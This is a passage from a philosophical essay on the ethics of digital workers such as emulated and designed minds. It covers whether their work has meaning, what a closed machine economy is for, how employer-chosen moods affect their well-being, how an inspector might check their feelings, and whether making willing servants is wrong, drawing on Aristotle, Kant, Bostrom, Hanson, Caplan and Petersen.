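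The same argument applies to Ana in reverse. Her life before the scan included a brother, a half-planned book and a wish to see Lisbon. If the firm now fills her days with checking leases, it can truthfully say that the work offers excellence, contribution and the rest, but that helps her no more than pottery helps the trucker. Work can be as good a source of meaning as any other and still not replace the particular things she had built her life around.

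Scripter, following the philosopher Harvey Lederman, allows that future generations who have never known work may have nothing to grieve for. By the same reasoning, a designed mind that has never known anything except work may have nothing to grieve for either. Susskind's suggestion implies that Leo will find meaning in leases, since he spends all his time on them. He might in time, as he gets to know the firm's clients and takes pride in his better reports. But on his first morning he has a strong liking for the work and no history with it, so on Scripter's account the meaning would still have to develop.

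Leo's real disadvantage appears when there are no more leases for him to check. Scripter borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams the idea of a ground project, an undertaking so central to someone that it gives her a reason to go on living. Most people have several, which gives them some protection. The trucker who loses his job may still have a marriage to look after and a daughter to teach to drive. If checking leases is Leo's only ground project and the firm buys a cheaper program to do it, he has no other to live for. The firm could change his desires so that he loved tax returns instead, and he might soon be cheerful again. But he would have good reason to object beforehand, because the new Leo would not care what happened to the tenants.

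## What a whole population of workers is for

Checking a lease is worth doing because somebody has to live with the result. But suppose Leo's tenants are digital workers too. They rent server space to keep accounts for a company that builds servers, and that company sells its servers to the workers who maintain the machines Leo runs on. Each worker can explain what her job is for by pointing to somebody else's job, but that doesn't explain what all the jobs together are for.

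### Bridles, horses and war

Philosophers have an old argument about chains like this one. For an economy, it goes roughly as follows:

1. If a task is worth doing only for the sake of something else, it gets its value from that other thing.
2. If the other thing is also worth having only for the sake of something further, it has no value of its own to give.
3. If everything in the economy is like this, nothing in it has any value to pass on.
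4. So if any of the work is worth doing, something must be valuable for its own sake.

The argument goes back to the opening of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle observes that people make bridles for riding and train cavalry for war. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, he says, the process would never end and our desire would be "empty and vain". He is writing about what we want, while the version above is about what is worth wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches the same point by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that they get what they need, and perhaps that is good because it pleases them, but eventually we have to say that something just is good.

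Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach accused Aristotle of fallaciously inferring that because every chain of purposes stops somewhere, they must all stop at the same place. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* repeats a common comparison with roads, which all end somewhere but not all in the same place. *Aristotle on the Best Good* (Vranas 2005) defends Aristotle against this charge. On this reading, Aristotle starts from the idea that we pursue everything for the sake of a single end, and uses the regress argument only to show that this end serves no other.

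But Vranas finds a different gap. A chain of purposes can run in a circle instead of stopping or going on for ever, with one thing done for a second, the second for a third, and the third for the first. Leo and his tenants are in a circle like this, which doesn't help explain why any of their work is worthwhile, just as two penniless people can't buy lunch by promising to lend each other the money. But Vranas also notes that we may want something in the circle for its own sake too. The members of a string quartet might play to pay the rent and pay the rent to have somewhere to rehearse, but if they also love playing, paying the rent is worthwhile.

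So the argument shows that an economy needs final value somewhere, but not that this value must lie outside the workers. Aristotle himself allows that an activity can be an end and that there may be several final ends.

Some philosophers reject the need for final value. John Dewey thought that an end in one context is a means in another, because solving one problem creates the next. Monroe Beardsley argued that all value is extrinsic, partly because we could never know that something had value of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that something might have such value even if we couldn't know it. Dewey's description fits most work, but relieving someone's pain is good even in the last minute of her life, when it leads to nothing further.

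*The Argument for a Final End in Nicomachean Ethics 1.1-2* presents another reading, in which Aristotle is giving practical advice: we do better to organise our lives around something we want for its own sake. A person can take this advice, but it is harder to apply to an economy because usually nobody plans it as a whole.

### The ascended economy

In his review of Hanson's book, Scott Alexander describes how a series of sensible business decisions could leave an economy without a point. He calls the result an "ascended economy", and he begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved wants something besides profit. Its inventor wants to improve human life, its workers are supporting their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother buys one of the cars to take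 her child to football practice.

The company then replaces its inventor with an algorithm that searches for better designs, its workers with robots, and its chief executive with a program that runs businesses better than he did. Each change makes the company more profitable. Next, an automated investment fund buys the shares, and the company switches to making batteries for lorries that carry raw materials between factories. Finally, the same thing happens everywhere, and automated banks lend to automated firms that sell only to one another. These firms could open mines, build railways and settle other planets without making anybody's life better.

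Alexander also sees a reason to doubt this story. The first companies have to sell to people, and later ones sell to those companies, so every company should serve some human want, however indirectly. A closed loop would have to form by accident. For example, a steel company might accept mining robots as payment while a robot company accepted steel, and the two could keep trading even if no one else wanted either product.

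He suggests that purposes might also drift when there are many firms between the raw material and the customer. Suppose there are 100 firms in a row, and each does 99 per cent of what the next one wants. If the losses compound, only about 37 per cent of the customer's purpose reaches the first firm. (This probably overstates the problem, because customers would move to suppliers who wasted less.)

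Alexander gives more reason to doubt that a closed economy would begin than that it would continue once it had. The last human owners might die out, or lose their property as Caplan feared, and firms that already traded mainly with one another could carry on. Alexander doesn't expect this, because he thinks superintelligent AI would probably transform the world first. His final stage has no conscious workers, which makes it easier to judge than a closed economy staffed by people like Ana.

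### A hundred units of output

Suppose an em economy produces 100 units of output a year. It spends 55 units on maintaining machines and 35 on running the workers, and pays the remaining 10 to outside owners, who are retired humans. If we ask an owner what the economy is for, she can point to the 10 units. She may think of the other 90 as costs and want them as low as possible.

Then the last owner dies, and the fund that holds her shares reinvests the 10 units in the same proportions as before. About 61 units now go to the machines and 39 to the workers. The workers do the same jobs and total output is still 100, but nobody can now say that the economy is for its owners.

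The 61 units can't be the point of the economy either, because machines don't benefit from maintenance. We maintain them for what they do, and all they do now is keep the workers and one another running. So the economy is for something only if the workers' lives have final value, in which case it is for the workers. If the workers are miserable, it would be better for the economy to stop.

Workers whose lives have final value after the last owner dies had lives with final value before then too. The owner was therefore wrong to count the 35 units only as a cost, because they were also spent on something good.

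Work that only keeps the workers going can still have a point, depending on the kind of life it supports. Few of us would call a village of farmers pointless because they eat everything they grow, export nothing and have no landlord to support. The farmers grow food to live, and they also sing, bring up children and argue about God. If all they did was grow grain to give them the strength to grow more, they would be much closer to Taylor's prisoners and their holes. The 39 units could similarly go towards friendships and absorbing work, or towards endless days of marking the word "indemnity".

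The same problem can arise in the workers' own lives. Suppose Nora, an em, repairs the computers that other ems run on. Her work is worthwhile if their lives are worth living. But if the only good thing about their lives is that they repair her computer, the justification is circular again. Their lives have to contain other good things, such as enjoying music or a friend's company, or understanding a proof. If enough of their lives do, Nora's repairs are worthwhile, and on Wolf's view they could give her life meaning if she loves the people she keeps running.

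### Nobody there to benefit

In the same paper as his scenario of endless drudgery, Bostrom describes another, "The Mindless Outsourcers", in which competition might remove the workers as well. Researchers learn to isolate the parts of an uploaded mind that do particular jobs, such as arithmetic or language, and connect them to other minds. An upload then finds it cheaper to hire an arithmetic module than to keep her own ability. Later she hires a module to put her thoughts into words, and finally one that reads her goals and makes her decisions for her. Uploads who still do their own thinking may enjoy it as a hobby, but more efficient rivals outcompete them.

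The result could be a rich and highly intelligent society with no conscious beings in it. Bostrom says its wealth would be useless because "there would be nobody there to benefit from it". He fears that the machines replacing biological humans would be unconscious. He doesn't object to the replacement itself, since he thinks a conscious machine could matter just as much. In the output example, the 39 units would then go to running unconscious modules, and none of the 100 would benefit anyone.

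The weakest step in the argument is from outsourcing to the loss of consciousness. Using calculators and hiring lawyers doesn't make people less conscious. Ana could hire modules for her sums and her contracts and still enjoy a concert. She would have to hand over much more before nobody was left to enjoy it, and the modules working together might have experiences of their own. Bostrom allows that bundles of abilities about the size of a human mind might be the most efficient, because a mathematics module may need a compatible language module. But he says we have no strong reason to expect this, which seems fair, since nobody knows whether useful work requires consciousness or could be done more efficiently without it.

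Unconscious workers are not bad in themselves, since, as Bostrom points out, robots without feelings could increase the resources available to beings who have them. While the owners are still receiving their 10 units, replacing a bored em with an unfeeling program might even be a kindness. If everyone outside has gone, replacing all the ems would remove the only people the economy could benefit. A firm that considers only costs would replace them in both cases.

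We can't assume that people who want conscious minds to survive would pay to help them survive. Bostrom compares the survival of such minds to a public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they pay for it. A million people might want it, but each might spend her money on something else because her own contribution would make almost no difference.

### What a founder might want

Even if a population's lives have final value, its founder may have had a bad reason for creating it. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant gives his formula of humanity, which says that we must never treat humanity, in ourselves or anyone else, merely as a means, but always also as an end. By "humanity" he means roughly the capacity to set ends and act for reasons, so Ana has it although she is software. We may still use people as means, as we do when we hire a plumber, provided we also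 treat them as ends. Kant's example of a violation is borrowing money with a promise we don't intend to keep, since the lender could not agree to what we are really doing.

Kant's formula is about how to treat people and doesn't measure how much value a population adds to the world. Kant says rational beings have a dignity "above all price", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading this as infinite value. On that reading, our world would be the best possible one simply because it contains rational beings, and Kant denied that it was.

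When a founder decides to create a population, there is nobody yet for her to treat well or badly. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant argues that because parents bring a child into the world without her consent, they owe it to her to make her content with her condition as far as they can, and they may not destroy her as if she were a thing they had made. If founders have similar duties, we can judge a founder's reason for creating workers by how it would lead her to treat them once they exist, especially if their interests conflict with her plan.

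Someone who creates a population of digital workers to serve people who already exist need not be treating the workers merely as means, provided she also cares about their lives and lets them refuse. But suppose she arranges for a trustee to shut them all down when the last owner dies, because they will then have nobody to serve. If the workers are enjoying their lives and want to continue, that instruction shows that she regarded them merely as means, however comfortable she made them.

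People also need only so much service. At the growth rate Hanson imagines, the owners' 10 units would grow several thousandfold in a year if their share stayed the same. Alexander imagines an economy so large that it fetches people water from glaciers on Pluto. If billions of minds exist to supply that water, the service is far too trivial to justify creating them, and the case for doing so has to depend on how good their lives are.

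A founder might instead create the workers for their own good. This seems the safest reason by Kant's standard, and it doesn't depend on anyone outside the economy. But it matters whether she cares about the workers or only about the total amount of well-being. If she cares only about the total, she might delete Ana to make room for someone 1 per cent happier. Ana could fairly complain that the founder valued her happiness without valuing her. (Comparing populations of different sizes raises further problems.)

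Growth is a worse reason. Aristotle says that wealth is "merely useful as a means to something else", and growth only gives us more of it. The founder might reply that a bigger economy will support better lives later. But then she really wants the better lives, and at some point she has to stop reinvesting and pay for them. If every generation lives as cheaply as possible so that the next can be larger, each one works only for the sake of a later one, which is the same regress we saw with tasks.

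Bostrom rejects the intuition some people may have that whatever spreads fastest deserves to win. If a plague killed every mammal, he argues, its success would not be a good thing, even though the germs had proved fitter. A founder who wanted only growth would be using the workers merely as a means to something that isn't worth having for its own sake.

### Leaving successors

The remaining reason is to have someone carry on after us. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine living to a normal age but knowing that a disaster will kill everyone else thirty days after we die. He thinks many of our projects would then seem to lose their value. A cancer researcher, for example, would know that hardly anyone would live to use a cure.

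We might react this way only because our friends and children would die in the disaster. So Scheffler also imagines that everyone becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, but the people now alive are the last there will ever be. He thinks this would be devastating too, and concludes that the meaning of our lives depends partly on strangers who will live after us.

Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that these strangers don't have to be human. Most of them won't be our own descendants anyway, so a genetic connection can't be what matters. He thinks it is enough that they see the world much as we do, care about similar things and continue projects such as science and art. His argument can be put like this:

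1. The lives that continue after we die are an important source of meaning in our own lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that make such a source of meaning more secure.
3. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological offspring to provide a future that sustains this meaning.
4. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

Danaher supports the third premise by saying that artificial offspring could avoid our diseases, do without air and water, and live long enough to travel to other stars. He doesn't ask anyone to stop having children. He also accepts that other considerations, such as the danger from machines more intelligent than us, might outweigh this reason.

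Workers built for profit could easily be bad successors. A billion minds that only want leases checked would not continue our science or read our novels. Danaher hopes that artificial offspring would be tireless and less prone to distraction, qualities an employer would also choose. But love and games distract from work too, and they are among the things we might most want to continue.

Danaher also treats consciousness too quickly. He says that sentience is probably valuable, but that we can only infer it from behaviour, in humans as well as machines. He concludes that we should worry no more about artificial offspring being unfeeling than about all future humans being unfeeling. But we have other evidence about future humans, because they will have nervous systems like ours. Bostrom's modules might seem conscious only because somebody trained them to behave like people. If they succeeded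 us without being conscious, they might preserve every novel, but nobody would be left to enjoy them.

The philosopher Mark Johnston objects that Scheffler's view makes life a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation depends on the next to give its life meaning. Danaher replies partly that the problems of some distant generation need not destroy the value of our lives now, and he suggests that artificial offspring might continue the line of generations indefinitely. The second reply doesn't solve the problem, because if each generation got its meaning only from the next, an endless line would have no more meaning than a short one, for the same reason that an endless chain of tasks would have no value. Scheffler's claim is more plausible if our lives have some value of their own and the people who come after us add to it.

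Danaher's reason for creating these offspring also sounds like a reason to use them. He argues that creating them would give our lives more meaning, so they would be means to something we want. But they need not be merely means, because he accepts that what happens to them matters. He also thinks that a being's moral status depends on what it is like now, and that we should not treat artificial offspring as inferior servants. Scheffler's infertility case also suggests that we get meaning from future people partly because we care about what happens to them. Someone who saw them only as a way to make his own life meaningful would lack that concern.

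This concern is hardest to act on if the successors change their minds. Danaher wants them to share enough of our values to continue our projects, and engineers might try to guarantee this by making those values impossible to revise. But a founder who treats her successors as ends in themselves has to let them give up our novels for something she would find dull, just as parents who hand over a family business have to accept that their children may sell it.

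## How well life would go for workers shaped to be productive

An economy can exist for its workers' sake only if their lives are good for them. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns against judging Ana's life by imagining how it would feel to work her hours, because an employer could change how the work feels to her without changing her hours.

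### Which mood is most productive?

Bostrom has in mind a competitive economy with little regulation. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. It would be easy to adjust an em's mood, using the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery.
2. So we can't infer how ems feel from the conditions they live in.
3. The owners of capital would choose the moods of their workers, and they would choose whatever brought the highest return.
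4. So how happy the workers are depends on which mood is most productive in each job.

We might hope to learn which mood that is from evidence about human beings. Bostrom cites worldwide surveys in which people rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, just above "quite happy". Other surveys, which ask how often people have recently had various good and bad feelings, give a net score of about 0.52 on a scale from -1 to 1. He offers the figures as a rough guide to how people feel during working hours, though the answers presumably also reflect their time outside work.

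Bostrom doubts that these findings extend to ems. Ems might work much harder than we do and be free from illness and noise, but he thinks such differences matter much less than the fact that somebody else would set their mood. A more careful argument from the surveys is that if people are moderately happy in most times and places, perhaps moderate happiness helped our ancestors to survive, and so might help ems to work. But a temperament that suited hunter-gatherers on the savannah need not suit modified ems in virtual offices. Cheerfulness may have spread because it showed others that a person was healthy and well liked, and an employer who can inspect an em directly has little use for such signals.

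In Bostrom's bleak case, unhappy workers are more productive than happy ones. Cheerful people may be more prone to flights of fancy, which most employers don't want to pay for, and the most productive attitude in most jobs might be an anxious determination to avoid mistakes. He imagines someone running on a steep treadmill, gasping for air, with a timer that shows more than forty-nine years until the next break, when the runner will die. In his hopeful case, the best state for most work is "joyful eagerness", and the em economy could be close to paradise. He claims only that we don't know which case to expect.

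His first step is weaker for early ems, because nobody will understand their brains well enough to change them much. Employers would get the moods they want mainly by selecting people who already have them, so evidence about productive humans would be quite relevant.

The third step also doesn't settle what happens when two moods are equally productive. Suppose a proofreader catches the same number of errors whether she works in dread or with quiet interest. An owner who cares only about returns has no reason to prefer dread, so even a mild scruple would be enough to spare her. But if she catches 1 per cent more errors when she works in dread, competitors without that scruple will undercut an owner who spares her, and she'll probably need a law to protect her.

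### Hunger, pain and threats

Hanson is more optimistic than Bostrom about poor ems, because they could escape most of what makes human poverty miserable. He also expects them to mind poverty less than we would, since almost everybody they know would be poor too. Caplan replies on Econlib that Hanson "greatly overstates the quality of life for ems". He argues that an employer who can spare an em hunger and pain can also inflict or threaten them, and he thinks the best way to make such threats credible is to carry them out.

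Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour. He thinks our best analogy for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and pain does not motivate them. Caplan replies at Econlib that research on motivation covers workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they worked fast and well in fear of execution. This is a single example, and those scientists also had privileges and an absorbing problem to work on.

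Caplan's argument about information is better. A slave-owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output will have to kill 90 per cent of his slaves. Harsh quotas are wasteful when the owner doesn't know what each worker can do. But the owner of an em could find out. In another post at Econlib (2016), Caplan suggests that the owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, and then threaten all the other copies with horrible pain unless they match the results. This would work for tasks that repeat but less well for research, because an owner who knows that one copy solved a problem in a day doesn't know how long the next problem should take.

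Caplan also expects employers to copy docile people, and argues in another Econlib post (2016) that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners needn't spend resources on torture and fear. This weakens his objection to Hanson, since a worker who would do her best anyway gives her owner little reason to hurt her. But the danger remains, because a firm could punish one em once and then copy her a thousand times, just as it could give a thousand workers the memory of one holiday.

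Hanson's list is mostly of bad things an em would avoid, and she could avoid them all and still be bored or lonely. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one commenter objects that luxurious surroundings can give only so much pleasure, and that workers who cared about them might lose out to workers who didn't. Hanson replies that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. Another comment quotes a saying that all we need to be really happy is "something to be enthusiastic about". That may well be true of people, but it makes an em's happiness depend on her enthusiasm, which Bostrom expects her employer to control.

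### A contented worker with no friends

Suppose Bostrom's hopeful case comes true for Milo, a designed mind who settles insurance claims. Milo is always content and always wants the next claim. He has no friends and has never wanted any. Whether his life goes well for him is a separate question from whether it has meaning. Parfit sorted the main theories of what makes a life go well into three groups: hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories.

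According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Milo's lack of friends would then matter only if it affected his mood, which it doesn't. On this view, how well his life goes depends on what his contentment feels like. If "content" means only that nothing bothers him, his life contains no pleasure and has about zero value, like a night of dreamless sleep. If he feels mild pleasure all day, his life is good, and it gets better the longer it lasts.

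Some people find this last point hard to accept. The philosopher Roger Crisp imagines a soul choosing between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster, which feels only the faintest pleasure but can live for as long as the soul likes. If only the total amount of pleasure matters, the oyster's life is better than Haydn's if it is long enough, and so is Milo's.

Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he wants. If Milo wants only to settle claims and settles 200 a day, he gets what he wants 200 times a day, and having no friends doesn't make his life worse because he doesn't want any. An example from Parfit makes this way of counting seem wrong. Suppose someone offers you a drug that brings no pleasure but leaves you each morning with a very strong desire for another dose, and you will always have plenty of it. You would satisfy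 a strong desire every day for the rest of your life, but few of us would think this made our lives better.

Parfit suggests that a desire theorist might count only people's desires about their lives as a whole. For example, you probably don't want to live as an addict, even with a reliable supply of the drug. Milo may have no desires about his life as a whole, in which case this version of the theory offers little basis for judging how well his life goes. But his engineers could make him want a life spent settling claims.

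Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for us whether or not we want them. Typical lists include friendship, knowledge, achievement and pleasure. Milo has some pleasure and perhaps a little achievement, but he lacks friendship, and on these theories that makes his life worse even though he never wanted friends.

A list made for human beings may not apply to Milo. Adult orangutans spend most of their time alone, and we don't normally pity them for it. A list theorist could say that friendship is good only for creatures with a social nature, but then the engineers could make a friendless life perfect for Milo by leaving that nature out. If the theorist says instead that friendship is good for every mind that can think, Milo is missing something important, even though a friend might only interrupt him. A mind without friends seems to be missing something important only if he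 could enjoy having one.

Some theories don't fit into Parfit's three groups. L. W. Sumner connects welfare closely with happiness or life satisfaction, and the philosopher Michael Plant points out that Sumner presents this view as a competitor to both hedonism and desire theories. Milo would presumably say he was very satisfied with his life if we asked him. But Sumner also requires a person's satisfaction to be informed and truly their own, because people can learn to be satisfied with very little.

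### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. The fox has stopped wanting the grapes because he can't have them, and he hasn't noticed that this is why. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning by experience that one doesn't like grapes. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it tends to reverse when the option becomes available, so the fox would probably eat the grapes if somebody lowered the branch.

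Martha Nussbaum applies the idea more widely in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India. The kiln paid women less than men and never promoted them, but Jayamma did not complain, because she took this to be how things were. Nussbaum argues that we can't measure how well people's lives are going just by asking whether they are satisfied. She proposes asking instead what they are able to do and be, including whether they can be healthy, work on equal terms and have friends.

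Unlike the fox, Milo never wanted friends, so he hasn't talked himself out of wanting them, and he has no suppressed wish that would return if we introduced him to someone. If adaptive preferences are a problem because people suppress what they really want, then Milo doesn't have that problem.

An em is different because she has earlier desires to suppress. Suppose the firm adjusts Ana so that she no longer misses her brother. Her desires have changed as the fox's did, but more thoroughly, and the firm made the change. We can't infer from her calm whether she is better off without him. On Elster's test, a firm that believed she was better off would be willing to restore the old setting for a week and ask her.

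But Jayamma may never have wanted equal pay either, and we still think the kiln treated her badly and that her life could have gone better. So the worry can't only be that an earlier desire was suppressed. Part of the problem is that her attitude had the wrong sort of cause. She accepted her wages because they were the only ones on offer, and she would have accepted worse ones just as readily. The cause of Milo's contentment is also unrelated to how good his life is. His engineers chose it before he settled his first claim, and they would have made him just as content with a duller job.

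Jayamma and Milo still differ. More money would have bought Jayamma better food and some security, which would have been good for her even if she had never thought to ask for it. Company would not benefit Milo in a similar way if his engineers gave him no capacity to enjoy it, but he is much more like Jayamma if they gave him that capacity and left out only the wish for company.

How much the origin of Milo's contentment matters depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist can ignore it, because a pleasant feeling is pleasant whoever arranged it. It matters more if we treat his satisfaction as a judgement about his life. If he would be satisfied with any life, we can't learn from his satisfaction whether his life is good, just as we can't learn about the food from a critic who gives every meal five stars.

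### Unhappy uploads who love life

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* the owners choose their workers' moods, but ems could also end up unhappy through their own choices. In *If Uploads Come First*, his first account of the scenario, Hanson (1994) imagines an upload (his word then for an em) who is a contract lawyer and is deciding whether to let someone copy her. He thinks she might agree if she expected the copy to find life "worth living", meaning better than never having existed. She will keep agreeing as long as copies earn enough for that, so the lawyers who ask least for their copies set the wage.

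Now suppose there are two such lawyers. Edith is cheerful but thinks a life without free evenings isn't worth starting, so she agrees to be copied only if her copies can afford free evenings. Dora is miserable most days but loves being alive, and she will agree to copies who earn just enough to pay for their hardware. If the two draft equally well, Dora's copies will fill the profession.

Dora is an example of a problem raised by Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford. He has written about a population of uploads that are unhappy and yet love life. Hanson concludes that most uploads would value life "even when life is hard or short", but Armstrong's case shows that this would tell us little about whether their lives were good. Competition favours uploads who want to go on living and will do it cheaply, whether or not they enjoy it. A million copies of Dora would all say they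 wanted to continue, but so would a million copies of somebody happy, so asking them wouldn't help us tell the two populations apart.

There are several ways someone could be unhappy and still want to live. *My attitude towards death* distinguishes fearing death from loving life, and a person who dreads dying may cling to a life she doesn't enjoy. Others stay alive for the sake of a child or an unfinished book. Wanting and enjoying can also occur separately in the brain. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge studied rats that had lost almost all of their dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation. They would not fetch food and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips when he put sugar in their mouths. Some addicts have the opposite problem and crave a drug they no longer much enjoy, and an upload could crave life in the same way.

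Even if getting what we want is all that matters, we would need to weigh everything Dora wants before deciding that her life was worth living. A desire theorist might reply that her life is going well because she wants to be alive and she is, but she also wants to sleep longer, see her friends and stop feeling wretched, and she gets none of these. Her wish to continue carries more weight if it rests on a judgement that her life contains enough good to make up for the misery than if it is a craving that would survive any amount of misery.

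*Superintelligence 18* quotes Hanson advising people who dislike his em world to study it from the point of view of its typical residents, and to "see what they enjoy and what fills them with pride". This is good advice, but if we followed it with Dora, we would find that she enjoys very little.

### What an inspector could look for

We usually find out how a person feels by asking her, watching what she chooses and listening to her tone of voice. This works fairly well because feelings, choices and words are connected in similar ways from one person to the next. Shulman and Bostrom warn that many of our moral intuitions and practices depend on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for digital minds. An engineer could change a digital worker's words without changing her feelings, or change her choices without changing her words or feelings.

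An inspector has a good place to start with an em, because it was copied from a human. Suppose researchers recorded Dora's brain before the scan, on good days and bad ones, when she had no reason to lie about how she felt. Her em goes through the same kinds of internal states, so an inspector could look for the patterns that went with misery in Dora. He could also compare the em with the scan to see what the firm had changed. If the firm had altered only the parts that control speech, the em would say it was happy but feel as bad as before.

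Milo is harder to assess because he has no original. An inspector could give him a bad day, with broken software and the same claim forty times over, and see whether his answers change. If he still reports perfect contentment, either his mood never varies or his reports don't depend on it. To find out which, the inspector would have to look inside Milo, perhaps at a copy saved before anybody trained him to talk about his moods. If that copy already had the state that now leads Milo to call himself content, and the state drew it back to whatever had produced it, as pleasure does in animals, that would be fair evidence that he enjoys his work. If the training taught him to say he is content in every state, his saying so isn't evidence of how he feels.

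Milo's choices are weaker evidence than they seem. Bostrom suggests that advanced artificial agents might be driven by an explicit representation of their goals and have nothing much like pleasure or pain. Such a mind might give up anything to get the next claim, yet feel nothing when it did.

Better evidence about Milo's mood would not settle every dispute about his well-being. Two inspectors could agree on everything he feels and wants but still disagree about whether he is worse off for having no friends, because they hold different theories of well-being. Examining Milo more closely would not show them which theory is correct. We can learn more from such evidence in Dora's case, since misery makes a life worse on any plausible theory.

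The inspector also has to be allowed in. Hanson noted in 1994 that someone could torture an upload without leaving direct physical evidence. A firm could torment a copy overnight, delete her and show the inspector a cheerful colleague in the morning. He would need records of every copy the firm had run, and the firm would have to be unable to edit them.

Bostrom recommends making sure that somebody could step in if the workers' lives turned out badly. He also thinks it could be desirable to give the workers an escape hatch, so that they could choose death if their lives became permanently worse than not existing. The hatch would help a worker who had stopped wanting to live, and if many workers used it, we'd have strong evidence that something was wrong. But Dora would never use it, so if no workers used it, that wouldn't show that their lives were good.

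## Making minds that want to serve

Suppose an inspector looks inside Milo and confirms that he enjoys settling insurance claims. Many people would still feel that the firm was wrong to make him that way, and they would probably feel this more strongly about a butler whose only wish was to please his employer. Such a butler would be a willing servant, a mind that has the moral standing of a person and whose maker gave it the desire to serve others. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2007) argues that making a willing servant can be permissible, a conclusion he did not expect to reach.

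### The Person-o-Matic

Petersen accepts that robots could be persons and that enslaving a person is wrong. But he thinks slavery means working against one's will, and a robot that longs to wash clothes is doing what it wants when it washes them. He sets two conditions. The maker has to build the desire into the mind from the start, because it is wrong to change the desires of an existing person who would have objected, whatever she is made of. The servant also has to be free to stop. A family could pay an engineer to make a laundry robot, much as parents pay an obstetrician, but they would not own it. If it lost interest in laundry and left, they would have no right to make it come back.

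In a later paper, *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen imagines a Person-o-Matic, a machine that makes a person to almost any specification at the push of a button. One button makes an ordinary baby from a couple's DNA. Few people who accept IVF could object to that, and if the material a mind runs on doesn't matter, they shouldn't object to a robot with the same kind of mind either. Another button makes somebody who enjoys green vegetables or mathematics more than most of us do. Parents work hard to give their children such tastes, so it would be odd to complain about getting the same result by design. A further button makes somebody who likes nothing better than making other people happy. The last row of buttons makes people who love folded laundry, safe driving or a well-run sewer. Sewage smells foul to us because of how we evolved, and a designed person might like it. Anyone who would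 press the early buttons but not the last ones has to explain the difference, which Petersen thinks is surprisingly hard.

He also argues against the view that design takes away freedom. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection might produce humans born with a strong love of mathematics or of helping others, and it would be odd to call them unfree. The Person-o-Matic could make an exact duplicate of one of them today. If the duplicate were unfree, two people identical down to the last molecule would differ in freedom only because of how they came to exist.

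This argument is more about the duplicate than about whoever made him. Two men can have identical scars, one from a fall and the other from an attack, but only the man who was attacked has a complaint against somebody. So even if the duplicate is as free as the evolved original, his maker might still have wronged him or acted badly in some other way.

### A desire that somebody else chose

The philosopher Steve Torrance argues that only organic creatures can have the moral properties of persons. Petersen suspects this view rests on the idea that a purpose designed by someone else can't be one's own. He replies that we then wouldn't be persons if God had made us, and our moral standing should hardly depend on whether creationism is false. Breeders also designed labradors to like fetching, but the dogs themselves clearly want to fetch.

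If the desire really is the servant's own, its makers owe it some help in satisfying it. Petersen says that if nudity came into fashion and there was no more washing to do, we would have to give the laundry robots clothes we had dirtied unnecessarily. We probably would owe them something, but their work would then be as pointless as the work of Taylor's prisoners. Providing it would also be expensive, because a firm that relies on this defence can't drop Leo when it finds a cheaper program, and might have to keep finding leases for him long after it stopped needing them checked.

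A robot designed to want to do laundry pursues its own end when it cleans our shirts, so using it conflicts less with Kant's rule against treating people merely as means than one might expect. This is a good account of how to treat such a robot once it exists, but it leaves open whether we respected the robot when we gave it that end for the sake of clean shirts.

One objection to making a robot that wants to do laundry may be that a life of laundry is a poor one. John Stuart Mill thought that people who have tried both intellectual and merely sensory pleasures prefer the intellectual ones. Petersen replies that a robot that had tried both laundry and Shakespeare might prefer laundry, or might listen to Mahler after a good day's washing. He adds that making the robot harms nobody if its life is worth living.

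Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, restates the defence using a human dishwasher. Suppose a man settles for a life of washing dishes after thinking it over, because he rather likes the work and the pay covers his modest wants. If his choice is reasonable, it seems reasonable to design a mind that will think it over and reach the same conclusion. The comparison is attractive because few of us want to say the dishwasher's life is beneath him. But nobody designed him to reach that conclusion, and the main objections to willing servants concern this difference.

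Petersen isn't sure he is right. He sometimes feels that there is something "ethically fishy" about the buttons he defends, and compares this feeling to the fear of a transparent bridge that you know is safe. He says gut reactions have a poor record, particularly about people who are not like us. Adam Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, replies that instinctive sympathy has also helped drive many moral reforms. Both are right about the history, so the feeling needs an argument to support it. Petersen also warned in 2007 that we would have a strong incentive to find robot servitude acceptable, as decent people once did with human slavery, and that we should leave a wide margin for error.

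### Manipulative makers

Bartek Chomanski (2019) argues in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* that people who make willing servants inevitably show an attitude close to manipulativeness, which he treats as a vice in Aristotle's sense, a fault of character. He accepts that making such servants might do more good than harm, and that they could be fully autonomous on some conceptions of autonomy. Because his objection is to the makers' character, it doesn't depend on showing that they made anyone worse off. Similarly, a host who flatters each guest in whatever way will get him the most favours behaves badly even if they all enjoy the evening.

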